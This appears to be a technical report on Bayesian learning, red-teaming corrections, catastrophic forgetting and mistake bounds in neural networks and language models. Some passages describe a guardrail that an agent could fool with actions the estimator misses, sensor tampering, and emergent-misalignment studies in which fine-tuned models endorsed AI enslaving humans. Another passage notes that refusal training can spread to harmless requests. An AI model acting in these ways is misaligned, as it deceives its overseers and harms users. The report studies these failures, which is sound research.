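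Now suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random. Each hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts and 0.1 to the other, so each contradiction divides its probability by nine relative to the hypotheses that agree. After the same two messages, rules 4, 5 and 6 have a probability of 28% each and the other five rules have 3% each. This is the weighted majority penalty with *b* = 1/9, applied after every example instead of only after mistakes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that elimination is impossible if the right behaviour is itself partly random, because even the true hypothesis will sometimes assign a low probability to what happens.

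### Averaging the hypotheses or picking one

*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) compares two ways to predict from a posterior. The *Bayes mixture* averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The other method uses only the most probable hypothesis. It is a form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, because the most probable hypothesis gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

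The bound for the mixture dates to Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work. It assumes that one hypothesis in the class, with prior weight *w*, correctly describes how the data arise. The squared error at each step is the sum, over the possible labels, of the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities. Over an infinite sequence, the expected total of these errors is at most ln(1/*w*).

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture contains the true hypothesis with weight *w*. If μ(x) is the true probability of a data sequence x and ξ(x) is the mixture's, then

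ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each prediction. The expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, which is at least as large as the squared error. So the squared errors also add up to at most ln(1/w).

The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in this bound. The class can be infinite, provided that a computer could list its members one by one and the prior gives each a positive weight. The bound is then finite whichever hypothesis is true, but it is larger when the true hypothesis has a smaller prior weight.

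For the single most probable hypothesis, Poland and Hutter prove a bound of 21/w. This is exponentially larger, since 1/w is the exponential of ln(1/w). For a class of 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, which is about a million, *w* is 2^−20 and the limits are as follows:

| | Whole posterior | One most probable hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, with definite rules and right labels | 20 | 1,048,575 |
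| Total squared error, in general | 13.9 | 22 million |

The first row repeats the bounds of log₂ |H| for halving and |H| − 1 for the consistent learner. Under a uniform prior, all surviving hypotheses are equally probable, so a learner that follows the most probable hypothesis is a consistent learner. The second row extends the comparison to random data, where the larger bound can't be improved in general, except for its constant of 21.

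Poland and Hutter show this with *N* equally weighted hypotheses about a sequence of ones and zeros. The true hypothesis predicts ones forever, and each of the others predicts a switch to zeros at a different time. At every step, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts that the switch comes now. A predictor that compares only the best hypothesis for "one" with the best for "zero" gives each a probability of 1/2, because the two hypotheses have equal weight. Its total squared error reaches (N − 1)/2, or about 500,000 for a million hypotheses. The mixture also counts the hypotheses on each side, and its total squared error never exceeds 1.3, however large *N* is. The message filter behaved the same way when the scores arrived in ascending order and each mistake eliminated only one rule.

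The gap is often smaller in practice. Poland and Hutter describe a second example, with biased coins, where the total error is also of order 1/w but accumulates so slowly that the predictions are good almost from the start. A mild condition on the prior guarantees this for independent data from a fixed source. Red-teaming does not provide such data, because testers choose each input in response to the current model.

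Poland and Hutter note that training a neural network with a suitable complexity penalty and then predicting with it alone is roughly the second method, so the comparison applies to neural networks.

### What a point estimate leaves out

Suppose a developer deploys rule 5 after the first two messages. The rule passes a score of 4 and blocks a score of 5, but it doesn't show that these two answers are less certain than the rest. The posterior does, because rules 4, 5 and 6 disagree only on those two scores.

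A point estimate also leaves out the other rules that haven't been refuted. If the next counterexample refutes rule 5, a Bayesian learner already has rules 4 and 6 with the right relative weights. A developer who kept only rule 5 can't tell which other rules the earlier messages refuted, and has to check the stored messages or risk returning to a refuted rule.

A posterior over fixed hypotheses does not depend on the order of the data, because it is a product with one factor for each example. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states this for independent observations. For the one-weight filter with a learning rate of 5, order does matter. Training on score 6 and then score 3 leaves its threshold at 8. In the opposite order, the filter correctly passes score 3, so it makes no update, and score 6 then lowers the threshold to 3. *Elastic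 weight consolidation*, a penalty on changing important weights, tries to carry over some of the information that the weights alone lack by approximating the posterior around their current values.

An *ensemble* is a substitute for the posterior that takes less computation. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network that fits all the data belongs to the version space, so the ensemble is a small sample from it, and disagreement among its members can serve as a warning. However, a small sample easily misses hypotheses with low posterior probability. If hypotheses with 5% of the posterior probability predict harm and the rest don't, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten independent samples will predict harm.

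### Gradient training as posterior sampling

Some researchers argue that a trained network is close to a random draw from the posterior. The randomness comes from the starting weights and from *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of the training data.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analyse SGD with a constant learning rate. The weights first approach a minimum of the loss and then fluctuate around it. Under the paper's assumptions, their long-run distribution is Gaussian, and a suitable learning rate and batch size bring it as close as possible to the posterior. The distribution widens with the learning rate and narrows with the batch size, so the spread from an untuned run can be quite different from the posterior's.

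Mandt and colleagues' analysis assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian and roughly constant, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic near the minimum. It therefore applies only near one minimum, and they say its assumptions often fail during the earlier search for that minimum. A posterior over a network's weights can include many distant minima, and a single training run would have to move between them to sample it.

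A related argument compares SGD with *Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise to gradient steps so that the weights eventually become samples from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would also sample from the posterior if its noise were equally strong in all directions, did not change with the weights, and had the right overall size. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses Langevin dynamics rather than plain SGD to connect training with Bayesian inference, and says the two differ in the source of their noise.

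Mingard and colleagues tested the idea directly by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. In one experiment, networks learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images, and training stopped once they made no errors on those images. The researchers then recorded how each network labelled 100 new images. There are 2^100 possible labellings, about 10^30, and all are compatible with the training data. The researchers compared how often SGD produced each labelling with that labelling's posterior probability, which they estimated using an approximation for very wide networks.

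SGD and the posterior gave very similar distributions over labellings. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples had 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. A few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in each distribution, and the probability of each of these under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The average error on the new images was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the posterior. Other small tasks and training methods gave similar results, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size.

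This is good evidence that, on small yes-or-no tasks, training mostly finds functions that both fit the data and are common among random networks. It is weaker evidence about large models. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which Wenzel and others sampled the posteriors of finite networks by another method and found larger differences.

Even if training sampled exactly from the posterior, a developer would deploy only one sample, not the whole posterior. The logarithmic bound for a randomly picked surviving hypothesis doesn't apply either, because red-teamers choose their inputs after the model has been picked.

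Mingard and colleagues also trained each network from random weights on the full training set. Incremental fine-tuning starts from the current weights and uses only the new counterexamples, so neither their experiment nor Mandt and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to produce a sample from the posterior given all the corrections.

### KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update

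Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fine-tune language models, has a separate Bayesian interpretation. Developers train the model to produce replies with a high reward, and usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a reply y, π is the new model, r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

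E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible π is

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. It is also the Hedge update, with rewards in place of losses and 1/β as the learning rate. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*, so it is highest when the two are equal.

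For example, suppose the original model answers a dangerous request 60% of the time and otherwise refuses, and that a refusal gets a reward of 1 and an answer gets 0. The ideal update lowers the rate of dangerous answers to 17% with β = 0.5 and to 0.007% with β = 0.1. Korbak and colleagues also consider an absolute requirement, such as never producing a curse word. The target then assigns zero probability to every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged, which is elimination in the strict sense.

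However, this update eliminates replies, not input-output rules. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explicitly fixes one prompt and derives a posterior over its outputs. This posterior doesn't determine how the model should behave on another prompt, and it contains no set of alternative models whose disagreement could serve as a warning.

If each round of training reached its ideal model exactly and the next round started from that model, the rewards would add up in the exponent, and the order of the rounds wouldn't matter. But a penalty computed only on the new prompts doesn't limit changes on other prompts, and real training only approximates the ideal model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that the usual algorithms optimize substitutes for the exact objective. There may also be no setting of the network's weights that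 produces the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in this case a very weak penalty pushes the model towards only a few of the acceptable replies that the original model could give.

The penalty may matter less than the theory implies. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the original model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regular patterns in such training, and that a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want.

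### Acting cautiously where hypotheses disagree

In several safety proposals, the learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and uses their disagreement to decide when to hold back. Cohen and colleagues describe a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator what to do. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior probability. A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.

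The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in this set gives it. Suppose the set contains two models, and one gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30% while the other gives them 40% and 60%. The learner takes the first action 40% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. If the models are definite rules, the learner acts only when all the plausible rules agree. The message filter with rules 4, 5 and 6 left would ask about scores 4 and 5 and handle all other scores alone.

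Cohen and colleagues prove that questions become rarer over time and that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays in the set. While it is in the set, events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. A failure therefore tends to lead to a question instead of a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues' toy example is a travel agency whose clients quit if a restaurant recommendation looks wrong. The learner had about half a million models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked roughly 487 questions per run, and no client quit. The theoretical limit on questions is much looser. It applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and with equal prior weights it would be about 2 × 10^50 in this example. The limit grows with the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness. Their guarantee also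 requires the true model to be in the class and α to be well below that model's prior weight, which is unknown.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to a guardrail that blocks another AI system's dangerous actions. They compare the posterior to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is right. If the right member is in a minority, averaging the members' forecasts can hide a real danger, but the highest forecast of harm can't underestimate it. The guardrail therefore uses the most pessimistic forecast among sufficiently plausible theories. If the plausibility threshold, α, is small enough, this forecast is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step, with a chosen level of confidence.

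One example involves two theories that fit the data equally well. In the first, a label reports whether harm occurred, and in the second, it reports whether a sensor recorded harm. The theories make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so no amount of data collected under those conditions can distinguish them. A point estimate may select the second theory, under which tampering with the sensor is harmless. The cautious set is likely to contain both, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

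The drawback is excessive caution. If all eight filter rules are plausible, a cautious filter blocks every message, because rule 1 predicts harm from all of them. Bengio and colleagues found this effect in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment demonstrates the trade-off but not a practical advantage over averaging.

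### Computing posteriors for large networks

The main objection is that nobody can compute such posteriors for a large network. The game had only 1,024 possible reward rules, so the learner could update every one. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the posterior of a neural network as often intractable. Researchers approximate it either with a simpler distribution or by drawing samples. Standard samplers need gradients over the full data set, which *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) considers often infeasible for large models. Its method instead uses gradients from small batches to sample the members of an ensemble. Each step then takes less computation, but Mandt and colleagues argue that such samplers can produce at most one useful independent sample per pass through the data.

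Bengio and colleagues reply that a guardrail has to judge only the action under consideration, not every possible input in advance. They propose *amortized inference*, which means training a neural network to estimate the posterior so that the heavy computation happens before deployment. They cite early successes with causal models and language models, and suggest that better sampling methods could help. Theories that explain only part of the data might also be enough, so developers would not need a single complete and correct model of the world.

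These replies make an approximate posterior plausible, but the guarantees apply to an exact one. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also list the estimator's errors as an open problem, since an agent could learn to propose actions whose danger the estimator misses. An amortized estimator is a network with a single setting of weights, so correcting it with gradient updates could undo earlier corrections.

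## What does a gradient update on one counterexample do to other inputs?

A network uses the same weights for every input, so a correction on one input can change its answers to others, including ones that seem unrelated. For a small enough step, a simple formula gives the direction and size of each change.

### The first-order effect

Let f(x) be the network's output on an input x. For simplicity, suppose this output is a single number and the message filter passes a message when the number is positive. The loss on x depends on the weights only through f(x), so by the chain rule its gradient is g(x) ∇f(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the loss rises with the output. A gradient update on x therefore changes the weights by −η g(x) ∇f(x).

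A small change in the weights changes the output on another input x′ by approximately the inner product of that change with ∇f(x′). So

Δf(x′) ≈ −η g(x) K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x).

K is the *neural tangent kernel*. It is large and positive when the same changes to the weights would raise both outputs. For x itself, K(x, x) is the squared length of a gradient and can't be negative, so a small step never moves the corrected output the wrong way. Dividing the formula for x′ by the one for x gives

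Δf(x′) ≈ [K(x′, x) / K(x, x)] Δf(x).

For example, suppose the filter wrongly passes a harmful message with an output of 2, and a correction lowers the output to −1. If the ratio of kernels is 0.2, the output on a second message falls by 0.6. This helps if the second message is also harmful. If it is harmless, the change is in the wrong direction, and the filter starts blocking the message if its output was between 0 and 0.6. A negative ratio raises the second output instead, which helps if the message is harmless and hurts if it is harmful. A ratio of zero leaves the second output unchanged.

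The one-weight filter outputs θ minus the score, so its gradient is 1 for every message and the ratio is always 1. This is why correcting score 6 with a large step also fixed score 7 and broke score 3. The lookup-table filter has a separate weight for each score, so the ratio between two different scores is zero, and correcting one score neither fixes nor breaks another.

Elimination also extends a correction to other inputs, as it did from score 6 to score 7, but it can't undo an earlier correction. A gradient update might undo one, because the kernel formula treats x′ the same way whether or not x′ was an earlier counterexample. An earlier correction at x′ is sure to survive only if the output there is far enough from the boundary.

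A language model's output is a list of scores, called *logits*, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the corresponding formula for training on x with the right answer y:

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

Here π(x′) is the list of probabilities for x′, and G is the difference between the predicted probabilities for x and the desired ones. K is now a matrix, because a change in one token's logit can affect other tokens' logits. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

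Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. An update on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other pictures of 4s, which is helpful, but also for pictures of 9s, because the two digits look alike. The update hardly changes the predictions for pictures that look very different from the one it was trained on.

### Fixing one error in a language model

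In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) measured this side effect in BART0 (400 million weights) and two versions of FLAN-T5 (780 million and 3 billion), all small models by current standards. They collected questions that each model got wrong and fixed each error separately, usually with 30 gradient updates on that one question. They then retested the model on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks in its earlier training.

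On average, fixing one error lowered BART0's score on the earlier tasks by 8.0%, but FLAN-T5's by less than 0.15%. These are net losses, so each old error that the update happened to correct offset a new one. Jin and Ren also fixed errors one after another in the same model. More than 95% of the corrections worked at first, but by the end the FLAN-T5 models correctly answered only 67% to 83% of the questions they had been corrected on.

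In one of its errors, FLAN-T5 answered "Media Release" when asked which of four options is *not* a type of research that could be used for evaluation. The answer key said "Behavior study". (The model's answer looks better, but this doesn't matter for the side effect.) After the correction, the model gave the answer in the key. But its answer also changed on whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates, from "duplicates", which was correct, to "not duplicates".

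The logits for the first token of the answer show how this happened:

| Question | Token | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 | +0.84 |
| | Media | −2.03 | −2.18 | −0.15 |
| | Not | −6.05 | −9.43 | −3.38 |
| | Duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 | −3.78 |
| Losing weight | Not | −2.30 | −2.56 | −0.26 |
| | Duplicates | −2.23 | −2.63 | −0.40 |

The correction greatly lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" on the research question. This made no difference there, because neither token had a realistic chance of being the answer. About a tenth of the drop carried over to the question about losing weight, where the two tokens were almost level. "Duplicates" went from 0.07 ahead of "not" to 0.07 behind.

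Jin and Ren tested several ways to forecast such losses without rerunning the model on every old example:

- The *frequency* method predicts that a correction will break an example if other corrections often broke it.
- The *fixed kernel* method calculates how logit changes carry over, using a kernel that is exact when only the model's final layer is trained.
- The *learned kernel* method trains another model to estimate how much of the change carries over.
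- The *learned classifier* method trains another model to predict directly whether the example will be lost.

The table gives their F1 scores, out of a maximum of 100. F1 is high only if a method catches most of the losses and raises few false alarms.

| Forecast | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 (780M), final layer trained | FLAN-T5 (780M), all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 56 | 60 | 48 |
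| Fixed kernel | 43 | 68 | 13 |
| Learned kernel | 57 | 61 | 41 |
| Learned classifier | 67 | 68 | 52 |

The fixed kernel did well when training changed only the final layer, but it failed on FLAN-T5 when training changed all the weights. The learned kernel was slightly better than the frequency method on BART0, but worse on FLAN-T5 when training changed all its weights. Jin and Ren think the learned kernel is too simple for FLAN-T5 because it ignores differences between tokens. The example about losing weight illustrates the problem, since "duplicates" would have stayed ahead by 0.03 if exactly a tenth of each change had carried over.

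The frequency method doesn't use the content of the correction, but it was still hard to outperform. Some examples seem to be fragile regardless of what the model learns next.

### From one step to a whole training run

The kernel formula describes one small step, but a correction usually takes many steps, and K can change after each one. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), K stays constant if the weights stay close enough to their starting values during fine-tuning, and it can then predict the result of training. Ordinary fine-tuning may not keep the weights that close.

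Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo language models on 85 tasks, one task per copy, and measured the damage to their performance on about 140,000 documents of the kind used in pre-training. For the smallest model, the inner product of the task and document gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with the damage. A much cruder predictor, which multiplied one number for how much damage each task does by one number for how fragile each document is, explained over half of the variation. The patterns of damage were more complicated in newer and more capable models.

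Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, found a similar gap between small changes and whole runs. They tracked the *margin* of individual facts, the difference in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest competitor. In models with up to 14 billion weights, a first-order model predicted how small changes to the weights would affect the margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions about forgetting based on this first-order model failed. In the smallest model tested, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which Su and Zhang had validated the first-order model.

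They could still bound the probability of forgetting for some facts by estimating, before a run of 40 to 80 updates, how much the margin's sensitivity to the weights would change during the run. If the effect of that change was smaller than the margin's distance from a boundary near zero, the fact could qualify for a guarantee. These guarantees held in all 112 conditions. A simpler bound that ignored the change in sensitivity covered more facts but failed in 14 conditions. The experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a popular optimizer for language models, the effects of small changes stopped being proportional to their size after about ten updates.

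The order of the updates can matter too. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) studied pairs of updates for different tasks in nine language models in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*. The first-order formula predicted the effect of single updates well. But for more than a third of the model and task-pair combinations, the order of two updates made a substantial difference at step sizes where each update was predictable on its own.

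This happens because the first update changes the gradient that the second one uses. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two tasks' losses, and H_A and H_B are the matrices of their second derivatives, the final weights differ between the two orders by about

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The formula matched the measured difference almost exactly when both used the same data, but it did not predict the effects on new data.

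### Answers that training never showed

A correction can also change the probabilities of other answers to the same question. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned language models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. For 500 of these questions, they regularly measured the probability of various answers that the training never paired with the question.

The preferred answer became steadily more likely. Rephrasings of it also became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Random sequences of words became less likely from the start. The kernel raises the probability of answers that resemble the preferred one, but probabilities must add up to 1, so when some answers gain probability, others must lose it. As the model learns the preferred answer, the updates become smaller and the boost to similar answers fades.

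The model also kept becoming more likely to answer a question with the preferred answer to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model uses material from one answer to respond to an unrelated question. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may similarly make it more likely to refuse harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to this problem, focusing on the first token of the reply because it largely determines whether the reply is safe.

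Training a model away from one bad answer can make another bad answer more likely. Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with instructions 70% of the time, a refusal 20% of the time and an insult 10% of the time, and a developer penalizes only the insult. With a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the logits, a single update lowers the probability of an insult to 2%. It also lowers the probability of a refusal to 14% and raises the probability of instructions to 83%.

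Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. Lowering the probability of an unlikely answer moves most of that probability to the answer that was already most likely, and other answers can lose probability too. They observed it in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If DPO runs too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors growing rapidly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimizer that reduces it.

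A developer can avoid some of this damage by training the model towards the right answer instead of only away from the wrong one. Ren and Sutherland also reduced the damage by first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when DPO began.

### Emergent misalignment

A striking example of spread is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. It gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, compared with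 0% for the original model. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters, not just the code. They also found more misalignment when a question's format resembled the training data, such as when they asked for the answer as a Python string. We would expect this if K is larger for similar inputs, but the relevant similarity may not be obvious to a person.

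Training on bad advice can affect other inputs just as widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of wrong answers in eight areas, including health, car maintenance and maths. Every set caused broad misalignment, while the corresponding sets of right answers did not. The researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in the model's internal activations. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. If bad car advice and criminal advice both depend on this feature, an update that strengthens it for one will also strengthen it for the other.

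In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activations shifted in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more alike for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. This supports an explanation based on similarity, but only indirectly, because the kernel compares gradients, not activations.

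The cause is still disputed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list competing explanations in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, based on personas, the intent implied by the data, and the training process itself. They tested eight models on 13 sets of harmful training data and found almost no misalignment in control models trained on good answers to the same prompts, so the bad answers cause the spread, not fine-tuning in general. But models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, which a single measure of similarity between prompts would not explain.

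Good behaviour can also spread to other inputs. Wang and colleagues trained a model on harmless examples after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 200 examples, which did not need to be about alignment, they no longer found misalignment in their tests. A few corrections can therefore repair behaviour on many inputs that no tester has tried, for the same reason that a few bad examples can damage it.

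Such repairs may be less thorough than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it, but the safe answers were longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code passed the standard tests almost perfectly after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight test questions when the prompt resembled its original coding data.

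## Can a learner that forgets still have a mistake bound?

A learner can forget old corrections and still make only a limited number of mistakes, as long as the update after each mistake moves its weights closer to a setting that is right about every example. The perceptron is the classic case, and the same argument covers a linear model trained to fit each new correction exactly. The argument can fail for deep networks.

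### The perceptron

The perceptron, which dates from the 1950s, has one weight for each number in its input. Its output, w·x, is the sum of each number times its weight. It answers +1 if the output is positive and −1 if the output is negative. An output of zero counts as wrong. The weights start at zero. After a wrong answer on an input x with label y, the perceptron adds yx to its weights, and after a right answer it changes nothing. This is online gradient descent on a loss that is zero whenever the answer is right.

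Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron makes at most (R/g)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest input and g is the *margin*. The proof assumes that some weight vector u of length 1 satisfies y(u·x) ≥ g for every input x with label y. This means the flat boundary defined by u separates the two kinds of input, and every input is at least g away from it.

The bound follows from the squared distance between the weights w and the point cu, where c = R²/g. A mistake changes this squared distance by

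2y(w·x) − 2cy(u·x) + ‖x‖² ≤ 0 − 2cg + R² = −R².

The first term can't be positive, because the perceptron misclassified the example. The squared distance starts at c² = R⁴/g², falls by at least R² with each mistake, and can't go below zero. So there are at most R²/g² mistakes.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights or on the number of hypotheses, which is infinite. Without a margin, an adversary could force endless mistakes, as with the threshold between 0 and 1.

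The perceptron stores no examples, and it can repeat a mistake that it has already corrected. Suppose that the input (1, 0) has label +1 and the input (2, 1) has label −1. The perceptron first errs on (1, 0), which changes its weights to (1, 0). Its output on (2, 1) is then 2, which is wrong, so it updates the weights to (−1, −1). This makes its output on (1, 0) equal to −1, which is wrong again. If the two inputs keep alternating, the perceptron errs seven times on the first and three times on the second before it reaches weights of (1, −3), which are right about both. It makes ten mistakes in total, and the bound for this pair is 50.

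### Training to convergence as projection

The perceptron takes one step per mistake, but developers usually keep training until the model gets the new counterexample right. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of training for a linear model, whose output is again w·x. The model learns a sequence of tasks, each a set of inputs with numerical targets. On each task, gradient descent starts from the current weights and runs until the error is zero, without access to the earlier tasks. The model has enough weights that each task has infinitely many exact solutions, and at least one setting of the weights, w*, fits all the tasks. In this report's terms, w* belongs to the joint solution set.

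Gradient descent on a linear model ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting point. Each refit is therefore a *projection*, a move to the nearest weights that satisfy the new task. Numerical analysts know this procedure as the Kaczmarz method, which dates from 1937. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes it as a way to solve a system of equations by picking one equation, moving to the nearest point that solves it, and repeating with another.

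A mistake bound follows from the geometry. Suppose a developer refits the model on one input x of length 1 with target y. The error before the refit is e = y − w·x, and the refit changes the weights to w + ex. Since w* fits the example, x·(w − w*) = −e, so

‖w + ex − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + 2e x·(w − w*) + e² = ‖w − w*‖² − e².

Each refit lowers the squared distance to w* by exactly the squared error. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the refit moves the weights at a right angle to the set that contains w*. The result holds for every joint solution, even if we don't know where any of them is.

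If the targets are +1 and −1, an output that is zero or has the wrong sign has an error of at least 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the squared distance from w* by at least 1. If the weights start at zero, this squared distance is initially ‖w*‖², so the model makes at most ‖w*‖² mistakes. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs and their order. Extra refits on inputs that the model already classified correctly don't weaken the bound, because no refit can increase the distance.

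For inputs of length up to R, the bound becomes R²‖w*‖². This has the same form as the perceptron's bound, because w* scaled to unit length has a margin of 1/‖w*‖.

The argument also covers training in batches. Fitting a whole batch moves the weights at least as far as fitting any single example in it. If the model fails on an example of length 1 in the batch, the refit lowers the squared distance by at least 1. So at most ‖w*‖² rounds can begin with a failure, however many counterexamples the testers find in each round.

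Training doesn't have to reach convergence. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, bound the total loss of single gradient steps for any sequence of examples. For inputs of length 1 and a loss of half the squared error, a learning rate of 1 fits each example in one step. With any learning rate η between 0 and 2, the squared errors add up to at most

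‖w*‖² / (η(2 − η)).

This limit is about five times as large at a learning rate of 0.1 as at a learning rate of 1. As η approaches 2, the limit grows without bound, because each step overshoots so far that it hardly reduces the distance.

### Two corrections that undo each other

A small example shows how a learner can forget repeatedly and still have a finite mistake bound. Input A is (1, 0) with target +1, and input B is (0.8, 0.6) with target −1. Both have length 1. The weights w* = (1, −3) fit both, giving 1 on A and 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 on B. Since ‖w*‖² = 1 + 9 = 10, the model can make at most ten mistakes.

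The weights start at zero, and the developer refits the model on A and B in turn:

| Refit | Input | Output before refit | Size of error | Squared distance to w* after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | B | 0.8 (wrong) | 1.8 | 5.76 |
| 3 | A | −0.44 (wrong) | 1.44 | 3.69 |
| 4 | B | 0.152 (wrong) | 1.152 | 2.36 |
| 5 | A | 0.0784 (right) | 0.9216 | 1.51 |
| 6 | B | −0.263 (right) | 0.737 | 0.97 |

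The first refit corrects A. Correcting B then makes A wrong again, and correcting A again makes B wrong. After the fourth refit, the model is right about both inputs, and it stays right as the refits continue. It has made four mistakes, counting the initial output of zero as a mistake.

The two corrections interfere because the inputs are similar. For a linear model, the kernel ratio from the previous section is the inner product of A and B, here 0.8. Each refit on one input therefore moves the output on the other 80% as far in the same direction, although the targets have opposite signs. From the third refit on, each error is 80% of the one before. The squared errors add up to exactly ten over infinitely many refits, but only the first four errors are large enough to be mistakes.

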